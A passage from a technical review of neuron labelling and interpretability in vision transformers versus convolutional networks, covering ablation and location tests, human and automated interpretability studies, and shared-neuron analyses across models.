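| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

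INVERT and CLIP-Dissect score about the same on the convolutional networks, but INVERT scores much higher on ViT-B/16 and CLIP-Dissect much higher on the other transformer. INVERT chooses labels that maximise AUC on labelled photographs, so the measure suits it. In the human ratings, CLIP-Dissect beats INVERT on ViT-B/16, although the two studies used different kinds of unit. MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas", which are hard to draw, so some of its low scores may be due to the image generator rather than the labels.

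A low-effort way to check for both kinds of error is to estimate recall from generated images and precision from people's ratings of images that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two in an F1 score. The rated images should come from the unit's whole active range, because rating only the top 20 would give the dog unit a precision of 100 per cent.

### Testing whether the network uses the unit

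A label could have high precision and recall even if its unit has no effect on the network's output. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the unit's value and measuring what happens to the output.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, did this with groups of MLP neurons. For each image, they built a "path" with one neuron from every block. They worked through the blocks in order, each time adding the neuron that gave the highest joint score,

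Σₙ wₙ ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αw₁, …, αw_N)/∂wₗ dα.

Here wₙ is the actual value of the neuron chosen in block n, F is the probability the network gives the correct class, and N is the number of neurons chosen so far. As α rises from 0 to 1, the chosen neurons go from zero to their actual values, and the score adds up how strongly F responds along the way.

They then set the whole path to zero or doubled it and did the same with the most active neuron in each block. The table shows the change in ImageNet accuracy in percentage points.

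| Model | Path set to zero | Most active set to zero | Path doubled | Most active doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −2.40 | +0.07 | +2.04 | −0.33 |
| ViT-B/32 | −3.81 | −0.15 | +3.06 | −0.45 |
| ViT-L/32 | −5.28 | +0.16 | +5.02 | −0.86 |
| MAE-B/16 | −26.50 | −2.80 | +7.28 | −1.00 |

A loss of 2.4 points is large for a path in ViT-B/16, which contains only 12 of the model's 36,864 neurons. In the three supervised models, removing the most active neurons made almost no difference. Strong activation on an image is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the neuron for that image.

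The selection uses each image's correct class, so it finds the neurons that matter most for a known answer. This explains why doubling them can raise accuracy, and it means a fixed set of neurons might have much less effect across all images. The pruning experiment by Wang and colleagues has a similar weakness. They kept only a few neurons per block, chosen separately for each class, and tested the pruned network on new images of that class, so the choice of neurons already contained information about the answer.

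The joint effect of a path's neurons can't confirm a label for any one of them, because it might come mostly from a single neuron or only from the combination. A lack of effect is just as hard to interpret, because other neurons can compensate for the ones removed, as they do in CLIP. Wang and colleagues didn't label the neurons, but they found that similar classes tend to share neurons on their paths. A neuron that appears on the paths of many dog breeds would be a good candidate for testing the label "dog".

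To test one unit, someone could set it to zero and calculate

(fall in accuracy on dogs) − (fall in accuracy on everything else).

Removing a neuron labelled "dog" should have a clearly larger effect than removing random neurons from the same block with similar activity. If it doesn't, other neurons may be compensating, and the next step is to remove all the neurons labelled "dog" together. Another way to limit compensation is to measure only one route to the output, as with second-order effects in CLIP.

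Even a clear result shows only that the unit matters on images of dogs. It might respond to collars or grass. Oikarinen and Weng's ablation score tests the label more directly by replacing the unit's real activations with those predicted from the label:

1 − Σ|loss with predictions − normal loss| / Σ|loss with the unit's average − normal loss|.

A label scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than using the unit's average value. In the last stage of ResNet-50, labels from network dissection scored 0.017, those from CLIP-Dissect 0.022 and those from Linear Explanations 0.073. The labels for these convolutional units therefore capture very little of what matters to the output. The test would be just as useful on a ViT but was not run on one.

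### Checking the location

None of these tests would detect it if a neuron labelled "dog" were active on the grass whenever a dog is present. Patch maps can be used to check this, although the test proposed here is not established.

It needs new images that contain the concept and have masks. With M(x) as the unit's active patches in image x, excluding outliers, and L(x) as the patches on the dog, the share of activity on the dog is

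Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x)|.

Dogs are often in the middle of a photograph, so a unit that responds to the middle of the frame could score well. Repeating the calculation with each mask swapped for one from another dog photograph gives a baseline. If 80 per cent of the activity falls inside the correct masks and 35 per cent inside the swapped ones, the unit's activity follows the dog's position. Figures of 40 and 35 per cent would be no reason to trust the label. Counting how many dogs have at least one active patch also helps, because a unit could be active mainly on dogs and still miss most of them.

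A unit may predict well whether an image contains a dog even though its active patches lie outside the dog. Covering the dog then shows whether the unit depends on the animal or on something that tends to appear with it. If it depends on the animal, the label "dog" can stand, with a note that the activity appears elsewhere in the image. If it depends on the surroundings, the label should name them.

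Correlation can also use one entry per patch instead of one per image. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their method ignores location but say this isn't a fundamental limit. Patches from the same image are not independent, so any error bars should come from resampling whole images.

### When to give no label

Labelling methods find a best match even for meaningless units, so researchers should set a cut-off score before they look at the results. One way is to shuffle a unit's activations among the images, run the labelling method again, and score the new label on held-out images. Repeating this many times shows which scores can arise by chance. A cut-off that 5 per cent of shuffled units pass would still give about 154 false labels in a block of 3,072 meaningless neurons. A cut-off that 0.1 per cent pass would give about three.

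A label can score far above chance and still be wrong for most of a unit's activity. The example unit's correlation of 0.08 with "dog" is one such case, in a set of 50,000 images. No measure has an agreed minimum score, so the threshold depends on what the label is for. A reasonable rule is to give no label if most of the active images lack the concept, if the location check fails without explanation, or if good methods give unrelated labels. *CoSy* shows a unit for which four methods gave very different labels.

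The example unit would get no label under this rule. One could report only that its strongest images show dogs, along with the precision and recall. The number of unlabelled units should also be reported, because leaving them out would make the layer look easier to interpret than it is.

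## Testing whether people can interpret transformer and convolutional units

The share of units that can be labelled may differ between networks. Labelling methods are a poor way to measure this, because they can only choose from their concept set and some work better on one architecture than on another. Researchers have therefore tested people directly, by showing them pictures that activate a unit and checking whether they recognise the pattern well enough to predict which other pictures will activate it, even if they can't name it.

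### Choosing between two pictures

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed participants nine ImageNet pictures that strongly activate a unit, nine that activate it least, and two new pictures, one from each end of the range. Participants had to pick the new picture that activates the unit more, so someone guessing would be right half the time.

Seven of the nine models were convolutional: GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and three versions of ResNet-50. One ResNet-50 was trained with CLIP, and another was trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input. The other two were ViT-B/32s, one a classifier and one from CLIP. For each model, Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, and 30 people judged each unit. The full dataset covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed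 the quality checks.

People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, with 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided that a gap of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they found none that large. People did slightly worse with the ViTs and ConvNeXt than with GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study, so nearly a decade of progress in accuracy had not made single units easier to understand.

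The study was too small to detect a difference of a few points. In a pilot, unit scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15. With 84 units per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is then

√(0.15²/84 + 0.15²/84) ≈ 0.023.

ResNet-50's lead of three points over ViT-B/32 is only 1.3 times as large.

A score of 80 per cent also makes units look easier to understand than they are, because the two new pictures came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues took them from around the 1st and 99th percentiles instead, accuracy dropped sharply. The units that people understood well in the easier version were not reliably the ones they understood well in the harder one. The harder version was tested only on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, so nobody knows whether accuracy would drop as much for a ViT.

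In the CLIP ResNet and the CLIP ViT, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than those in early layers. This trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. A comparison based on one layer per model could therefore favour either architecture, depending on the layers chosen.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated index of interpretability and checked it against people's choices in the two-choice task. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the task itself.

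Their method uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating examples, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new pictures. With s(q, E) as the average similarity between a picture and a set of examples, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human scores. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

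The automated scores correlate with the human ones at 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data would limit even a perfect method to about 0.82. The method also correctly predicted which untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest for new participants.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Scores varied much more within a single network. Among the ResNet-50 units that people had not yet judged, the 42 hardest averaged 0.59 and the 42 easiest averaged 0.99. The best units scored about equally well in most models, and much of the variation in the averages came from how many units scored close to chance. The choice of units therefore matters more for labelling neurons than the choice of network.

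More accurate models tended to have lower scores. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was between about −0.5 and −0.6, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation between models. When a ResNet-50 was trained, its average score rose to around 0.93 in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A high score can therefore come from very simple units. Even before training, the network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour.

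The type of layer also made a small difference. Linear layers scored highest, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. This should help the ViTs, because their averages include only linear layers, while those of convolutional networks often include normalisation units. Even so, the two ViT-B/32 models and ConvNeXt scored lowest among the nine models from the 2023 study.

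It is unclear which ViT units these averages cover. The 2024 paper describes them as linear layers in the attention heads, but it cites the 2023 study as its precedent, and that study used MLP layers. The difference matters because there is much less reason to expect a single query or key coordinate to have a meaning than an MLP neuron.

Scores also changed with depth. They started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. This fits the advice to label neurons in blocks 8 to 11 of a 12-block ViT and to avoid block 12, although the curve combines many architectures. Wider layers also scored higher, which fits Ghiasi and colleagues' explanation of why MLP neurons are clear. But wider layers are often deeper, and the analysis doesn't separate the effects of width and depth.

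Both studies averaged each convolutional map into one number per picture and asked people about whole pictures, so neither used the location of a unit's activity. A high score therefore doesn't make a patch activation map more trustworthy. People could get every trial right for a feature like "Despair" even though its map highlights a patch of floor.

### Correct answers by elimination

A participant can solve the two-choice task either by recognising what the strongly activating examples share or by noticing that one of the new pictures resembles the weakly activating examples and choosing the other. If all the weak examples and one of the new pictures show corn, the answer is obvious, but the participant has learned only that the unit doesn't detect corn.

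Colin and colleagues measured how much elimination helps. They repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These pictures reveal little or nothing about what the unit detects, so participants should have scored about 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), so elimination helped them more with the ResNet.

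The table compares two ways to correct the original scores.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues used subtraction, which turns ResNet-50's lead of three points into a deficit of about three. (They give the ViT's margin as 27 points, presumably from unrounded scores.) But subtraction assumes that elimination adds the same number of correct answers whether or not people understand the unit. Someone who recognises the pattern doesn't need elimination. If people understand the unit on a share k of trials and otherwise do no better than the baseline b, their accuracy is

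k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b).

For ResNet-50 this gives 23/40, and for ViT-B/32 it gives 26.4/46.4. The two models are then almost exactly equal.

The reversal is also within the margin of error. The ViT's corrected lead is 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points from the spread in the 2023 pilot and the uncertainty in both baselines. The control experiment therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50's units are easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the ViT's units are easier. The other seven models have no measured baseline, so their scores can't be corrected.

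The automated score has the same weakness. If the strong examples are uninformative, so that both new pictures resemble them equally, the expression in square brackets reduces to

s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻).

This is positive whenever the weakly activating picture looks more like the weak examples, so p is above one half even though the strong examples are uninformative. The ranking of 835 models may therefore partly reflect how similar each model's weak examples are to one another. Rerunning the automated score with middle-ranked pictures in place of E⁺ would give every model a baseline without new participants.

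### Pointing and naming

To rule out answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with a pointing task and a naming task. In the pointing task, people click where they expect an SAE feature to be active. In the naming task, they describe the feature in their own words. Both groups saw a generated picture that excites the feature, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of those photographs, but no weakly activating examples.

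Colin and colleagues used the same 559 ImageNet pictures for all six ViTs so that the features they tested would be comparable. For each picture, they chose the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier's answer, leaving out features that were active on more than 10 per cent of patches. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The score for a click depends on how the heatmap value there ranks among all the pixels in the picture. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower or equal value, and m the same share for a pixel with the average value. The score is

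0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If 70 per cent of pixels fall below the average value, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 35th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the share of pixels below the average value, which gives 0.40 in this example. Features with compact heatmaps usually have a higher m, so the scale puts them at a slight disadvantage.

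They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and crops from the nine photographs, where chance is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table gives median task scores and average confidence. Pointing is scored from 0 to 100.

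| Model | Pointing | Pointing, second heatmap method | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S/16 | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
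| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B did better than all four self-supervised or image-text models of the same size on pointing, plausibility and agreement. It still led when Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with heatmaps from a different method, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank to 1.4 points. The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, scored below both DINOv3 and CLIP after this rescoring, so the evidence for an advantage is weaker for supervised models in general than for ViT-B.

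People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on pointing and agreement. So a researcher who looks through a model's top pictures and feels sure of the pattern could easily be wrong.

The choice of pictures may favour the supervised models. Colin and colleagues trained the SAEs on ImageNet and selected features for their importance in recognising ImageNet classes, the same classes that supervised models of this kind learn. A self-supervised model's clearest features might be useful for other tasks and so never appear in the test. People may also click on the most prominent object when they don't understand a feature, which would help any model whose important features lie on the main object. Repeating the pointing task with uninformative examples would show how much this affects the results.

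Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, also found that self-supervised and foundation models scored below supervised ones when people pointed to SAE features. This is closely related work by some of the same researchers, so it isn't an independent check.

### Locality as a predictor

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of a model that go with high scores. The best predictor was locality, which they measured with the Hoyer index,

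H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where x holds the n values of a heatmap, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their sizes and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if every value is the same and 1 if only a single value is above zero. On a 14×14 grid, a map with equal activity on four cells and none elsewhere has an H of (14 − 2)/13 = 0.92. If the activity covers 49 cells, H falls to 0.54.

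Across the six models, average locality correlated with pointing at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. A compact heatmap would make pointing easier in any case, because it gives people a definite place to click. The correlations with the naming scores, plausibility and agreement, are more informative because those scores don't depend on a click.

The Hoyer index ignores where the active cells are, so four cells scattered over the picture score the same as four adjacent ones. Colin and colleagues also measured how well each heatmap compresses as an image file, because grouped activity compresses better. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to score higher, but the correlation was statistically significant only for agreement.

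Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2023 that a clear local peak doesn't reliably make a unit easier to understand. Within each convolutional network, the correlation between the contrast of a unit's activation map and people's accuracy was between −0.24 and 0.14. The two findings could both be correct, because one concerns differences between six ViTs and the other concerns differences between units in the same network. People doing the two-choice task also have no reason to care whether activity is compact. Still, the 2023 result is a good reason not to use locality to decide which neurons in a model are worth labelling.

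Locality could also be a proxy for something else the supervised models share. Models whose features matched people's broad judgements of similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, scored higher too, and six models are too few to separate this from locality.

Six models are also too few to distinguish a moderate negative correlation between interpretability and accuracy from none. Colin and colleagues describe interpretability as largely independent of performance because its correlation with ImageNet accuracy was not significant. But the correlation between accuracy and pointing was −0.48, close to the roughly −0.5 that the automated score gave across 835 models.

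These results also cover only the final layers. The heatmaps show what a feature depends on, so a model could do well in the pointing task even if its patch activation maps are misleading. The study included no convolutional network, so it can't show whether ViT units are easier or harder to interpret than convolutional ones.

### Neurons and dictionary features

Switching from neurons to SAE features changes what such a comparison measures. When people judge neurons, a model may score badly because of superposition, even if its features are clear. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could interpret convolutional networks using neurons and using features from dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes SAEs. It found that using neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects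 some models more than others.

In one GoogLeNet layer, the original units already averaged 0.91 on the automated score, and SAE features scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer where the original units averaged 0.854, the best SAE reached 0.922 with ten times as many features as the layer had units. SAEs may therefore help most where the original units are hard to interpret, but two layers are too few to be sure, and both are convolutional.

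There is little comparable evidence for ViT neurons. In a pilot by Colin and colleagues, 80 DINOv2 neurons had an average score of 0.56. DINOv2's SAE features later had a median score of 0.71 in the pointing task. This suggests that the neurons were harder to interpret, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

SAE features have a disadvantage as units because they depend on the SAE as well as the network, whereas the neurons of a trained network are fixed. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE from a different random starting point, only 50.1 per cent of CLIP's features had a close match in the new set, compared with 80.4 per cent for the supervised ViT-B. A label for a CLIP feature may therefore not apply to anything in another researcher's SAE. The comparison between models still holds, because restricting the pointing scores to matched features changed them by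 at most 3.3 points.

### What the comparison between architectures supports

There is no good evidence yet that people find ViT units harder or easier to interpret than convolutional ones. The best direct comparison is between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and its result depends on how one corrects for elimination. Studies that report a clear difference compare units that differ in more than architecture.

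*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, reports that ResNet units are clearer than ViT units. Its measure of clarity is the average similarity between the pictures that most activate a unit,

(1 / (n(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where v₁ to vₙ are the pictures' vectors in a model such as CLIP. Elimination can't raise this score, because it uses no weakly activating pictures, and in user studies the computed measures correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements. But the comparison used the penultimate layer of each network. In a ResNet, the units there follow a ReLU. In a ViT, the penultimate layer usually consists of coordinates of the final token vector, which have no nonlinearity of their own. The paper itself suggests the lack of ReLUs in ViTs as the reason for their lower clarity. A test of MLP neurons after the GELU could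 give a different answer.

ConvNeXt has no attention layers but, like a ViT, uses GELU and layer normalisation. It scored near the two ViTs in both Zimmermann studies, which suggests that attention may not be the cause of the ViTs' slightly lower scores. But ConvNeXt is also more accurate than the older convolutional networks, so accuracy could be the reason instead.

Training can matter at least as much as architecture. The supervised ViT-B and DINOv2 have nearly the same design, but their pointing scores differ by 15 points. SemanticLens found that a more thoroughly trained version of ResNet-50 had clearer units than the original, but the automated two-choice score fell during most of a ResNet-50's training. The two results come from different training recipes, and SemanticLens looked only at the penultimate layer, where longer training may make units more specific to one class. If a ViT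 and a ResNet were trained differently, a difference in how clear their units are could be due to training rather than architecture.

A fairer test could compare MLP neurons from blocks 8 to 11 of ViT-B/16 with ReLU channels from stage conv4_x of ResNet-50, which have the same 14×14 grid. Both networks would need the same training images and a similar training recipe. Participants could see the activation maps as well as the pictures, and a control group with uninformative examples would give each network its own baseline. If unit scores again had a standard deviation of 0.15, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference would require

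2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.03² ≈ 392

units from each network, before allowing for uncertainty in the baselines. That is more than four times as many as Zimmermann and colleagues tested per model in 2023.

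## Comparing what transformer and convolutional units respond to

Two networks can be equally easy to interpret and still detect different things. Researchers have compared what networks detect by counting the labels in each layer, testing which parts of an image each network needs, and looking for pairs of units with matching activation maps.

### Labels from the first layer to the last

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in all 12 blocks of four ViTs (a supervised classifier, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE) and in five layers of a ResNet-50. They used CLIP-Dissect, which names units by CLIP's similarity scores. The probing set had 113,305 images from ImageNet's validation set and Broden, and the concept set was the 20,000 most common English words.

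After dropping low-scoring labels, the researchers had 1,450 different words left. They sorted these into categories with the help of two chatbots and checked the result by hand. In all four ViTs, colours are the largest category in the first layer and have almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials are common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants become dominant in the late ones. ResNet-50 follows the same order, but its middle layers have more texture labels and fewer labels for objects and natural things than those of the ViTs.

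Labels also become more varied with depth. Early ViT layers have fewer than 100 distinct labels, and late layers have about twice as many. Roughly 320 units per layer kept their labels, so each label in an early layer applies to more than three units on average. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 units have the label "green".

Dorszewski and colleagues also used a separate model to estimate how complex each unit's top five images would look to people. Complexity rose with depth in every ViT except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped and rose again at the end. This result doesn't depend on the words CLIP assigns, so it helps support the move from simple to complex patterns.

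The labels also depend on the training method. Textures account for almost half of the labelled units in MAE's middle layers. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled units are named after activities, such as golf or cooking. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP learned from captions, which often describe what people are doing. But the labels also came from CLIP, which scored whole images, so a unit labelled "golf" might respond only to mown grass. Patch maps or human descriptions for a sample of these units would help show what they respond to.

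Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the ViTs on either 200 bird species or eight types of blood cell. Afterwards, the late layers had fewer distinct labels, and the blood-cell models had more labels for colours and textures and fewer for objects and activities. Labels can therefore change even when the architecture stays the same. This complicates the comparison with ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the supervised ViT was trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k.

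### Why the counts can't rank the architectures

The ViT units in this study were the 768 outputs of each block's MLP, not its 3,072 hidden neurons. These outputs are less likely to be individually meaningful because they have no nonlinearity of their own. The general trend probably holds for hidden neurons too, because the pictures Ghiasi and colleagues generated for them also progress from edges and textures to whole objects.

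The cut-off for keeping a label is a bigger problem, because Dorszewski and colleagues set it at each layer's own average score. If every score in a layer rose by 0.1, the cut-off would too, and the same units would pass. On average, 309 to 331 of the 768 units in each ViT layer passed (40 to 43 per cent), compared with 41 to 44 per cent in the last three ResNet-50 layers. These figures are similar because of the cut-off, and a layer of meaningless units could produce much the same share.

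The study therefore can't show which architecture has more interpretable units, and Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off hides such differences. They report that DINOv2 would stand out from the other ViTs with a fixed cut-off, because its average score was 0.21 and theirs were 0.17. ResNet-50 also averaged 0.21, but its units aren't necessarily clearer than those of most ViTs, because CLIP-Dissect scores depend on the other units in the layer. The numbers of distinct labels aren't comparable between architectures either, since 32 units kept their labels in the first ResNet layer and 893 in the last.

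### Backgrounds and textures

The larger share of texture labels in ResNet-50 fits an earlier result. When Ghiasi and colleagues removed fine detail from ImageNet test images with a low-pass filter, accuracy fell sharply for ResNets and much less for ViTs.

They also used ImageNet's bounding boxes to hide either the object or everything around it. In the table, the first column gives top-5 accuracy on whole images, and the other two give accuracy as a percentage of that figure.

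| Model | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 31.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 33.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9 | 90.7 | 19.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.6 | 89.6 | 17.5 |

ResNet-152 is slightly more accurate than ViT-B/32 on whole images but does worse on both altered versions, so overall accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that a box around an object also contains some background, which could help the ViTs in the object-only test. The background-only test avoids this problem, although the shape of the missing rectangle may still give a clue to what the object is.

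The ViTs lead in both tests, so they may just cope better when part of an image is missing. Both this test and the texture test also measure whole models. A network could get most of its background information from a few units, or have many background units that barely affect its answer. Comparing individual units would require measuring how much of each unit's active area lies outside the object's box, using the same images and grid for both networks.

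### Finding the same unit in different networks

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares units directly by their maps, without labels. The study covers three ResNet-50s (supervised, DINO and CLIP) and two vision transformers (DINO and MAE). It uses values after the ReLU or GELU, because these give the most distinct maps. For each pair of units, it enlarges the smaller map to the size of the larger one and calculates the correlation

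r(u, v) = (1/N) Σ [(u − ū)/σ(u)] · [(v − v̄)/σ(v)].

Here u and v are the values of the two units at the same position in the same image, ū and v̄ are their averages, σ is the standard deviation, and the sum covers all N positions in all the images. A unit for dogs' ears and one for dogs' paws would score low, even if the same photographs activate both. A pair counts as a match only if each unit is among the five that score highest with the other.

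The study matches each of the five networks with a GAN, a network that generates images, rather than with one another. It uses 1,600 images that the GAN produced. Units in different networks count as shared if they match the same GAN unit, and this typically yields about 50 shared concepts. For images of tench, a kind of fish, the concepts include the fish, a person's head, hands and shirt, and also contours, shading and skin tone. Broden has no labels for contours or shading, so network dissection could not have named those units correctly.

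This is good evidence that convolutional networks and transformers develop some similar units, even when they are trained differently. However, comparing the units through a GAN weakens this evidence. If a ResNet unit and a ViT unit each have a correlation of r with the same GAN unit, the correlation between them could be as low as 2r² − 1, which is 0.62 when r is 0.9 but −0.02 when r is 0.7. It would be easy to check their correlation directly, since both networks can process the same images.

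Matching units can also share a mistake. In one image of a dog whose tongue isn't visible, the GAN and the DINO ResNet both have a unit that is active where the tongue would normally be. The researchers suggest that such units may respond to the surroundings where a tongue usually appears. Two units would also match if both were active along the top edge of every image, whatever it showed.

### Shared neurons in larger models

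*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. All its vision models are transformers, so the study can't show whether the same trend holds between transformers and convolutional networks, but it does use hidden MLP neurons and their patch maps. Dravid and colleagues removed the class and register tokens, resampled the maps to a common grid, and calculated correlations over 50,000 generated images. They kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match.

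They matched OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio (a model that learns by filling in hidden patches) with image-generating transformers of similar size. The models had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons followed

shared neurons = c · xᵅ,

where x is the average number of neurons in the matched models, c is a constant and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total would fall by 60 per cent. The curves fit very closely, with an R² of around 0.99, but each vision curve has only three to five points, so the exact exponents are uncertain.

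Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size. The scaling trend also disappeared when Dravid and colleagues scrambled the pairing of inputs between the models. To see whether generated images distort the results, they matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on both real and generated images. The generated images gave about 93 per cent as many matches, with an overlap of roughly 0.8 between the two sets. DINOv3 was an exception to the scaling trend, perhaps because its training places extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

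Dravid and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, along with the activation maps, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As OpenCLIP models grew, the proportion judged to have a single meaning rose among the shared neurons and fell among the rest. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern.

In a separate check, GPT-5.4 predicted with 79.2 per cent accuracy which of ten new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the activating images ranked just below the top 20 and the others came from the bottom half. The judgements therefore apply mainly to strong activations. The difference between shared and other neurons is more reliable than the exact percentages, since it stayed stable whether GPT-5.4 received 2 or 50 images per neuron.

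Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of limited capacity. Suppose that the importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Let s(r) measure how well a single neuron isolates that feature, as the variance the feature causes in the neuron's activity divided by the variance from everything else. The network has N neurons and a total budget for isolation of κN, where κ is a constant. The best way to divide the budget maximises

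Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + s(r)), subject to Σᵣ s(r) ≤ κN.

The solution isolates features up to a cut-off rank that grows in proportion to N^(1/β), and leaves the rest mixed. The number of well-isolated features therefore grows more slowly than the number of neurons, while the most important features become better isolated. If two networks each have a neuron with isolation s for the same feature, the model predicts a correlation of s/(s + 1) between them, which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.9 for s = 9. Neurons that mix features are harder to match because each network mixes features differently.

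Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. The exponents alone are weak evidence for the model, because it doesn't predict β. The growing difference between shared and other neurons is a better test, because the model predicts its direction for any β.

### Transferring a label

If a ResNet channel has a reliable label and a ViT neuron has nearly the same map, that label is a good candidate for the neuron. But a close match doesn't guarantee that the label will fit. If the label's correlation with the channel is r₁, and the channel's correlation with the neuron is r₂, the label's correlation with the neuron could be as low as

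r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If a label's correlation with one neuron is 0.9, and that neuron's correlation with a second is also 0.9, the label's correlation with the second neuron is at least 0.62. If the label's correlation with the first neuron is instead 0.35, the average that Oikarinen and colleagues found for the best labels on ViT-B/16, the minimum falls to −0.09. Anyone who transfers a label should therefore test it on the new neuron. Agreement between two networks isn't independent evidence for the label either, because both may have learned the same association from similar images.

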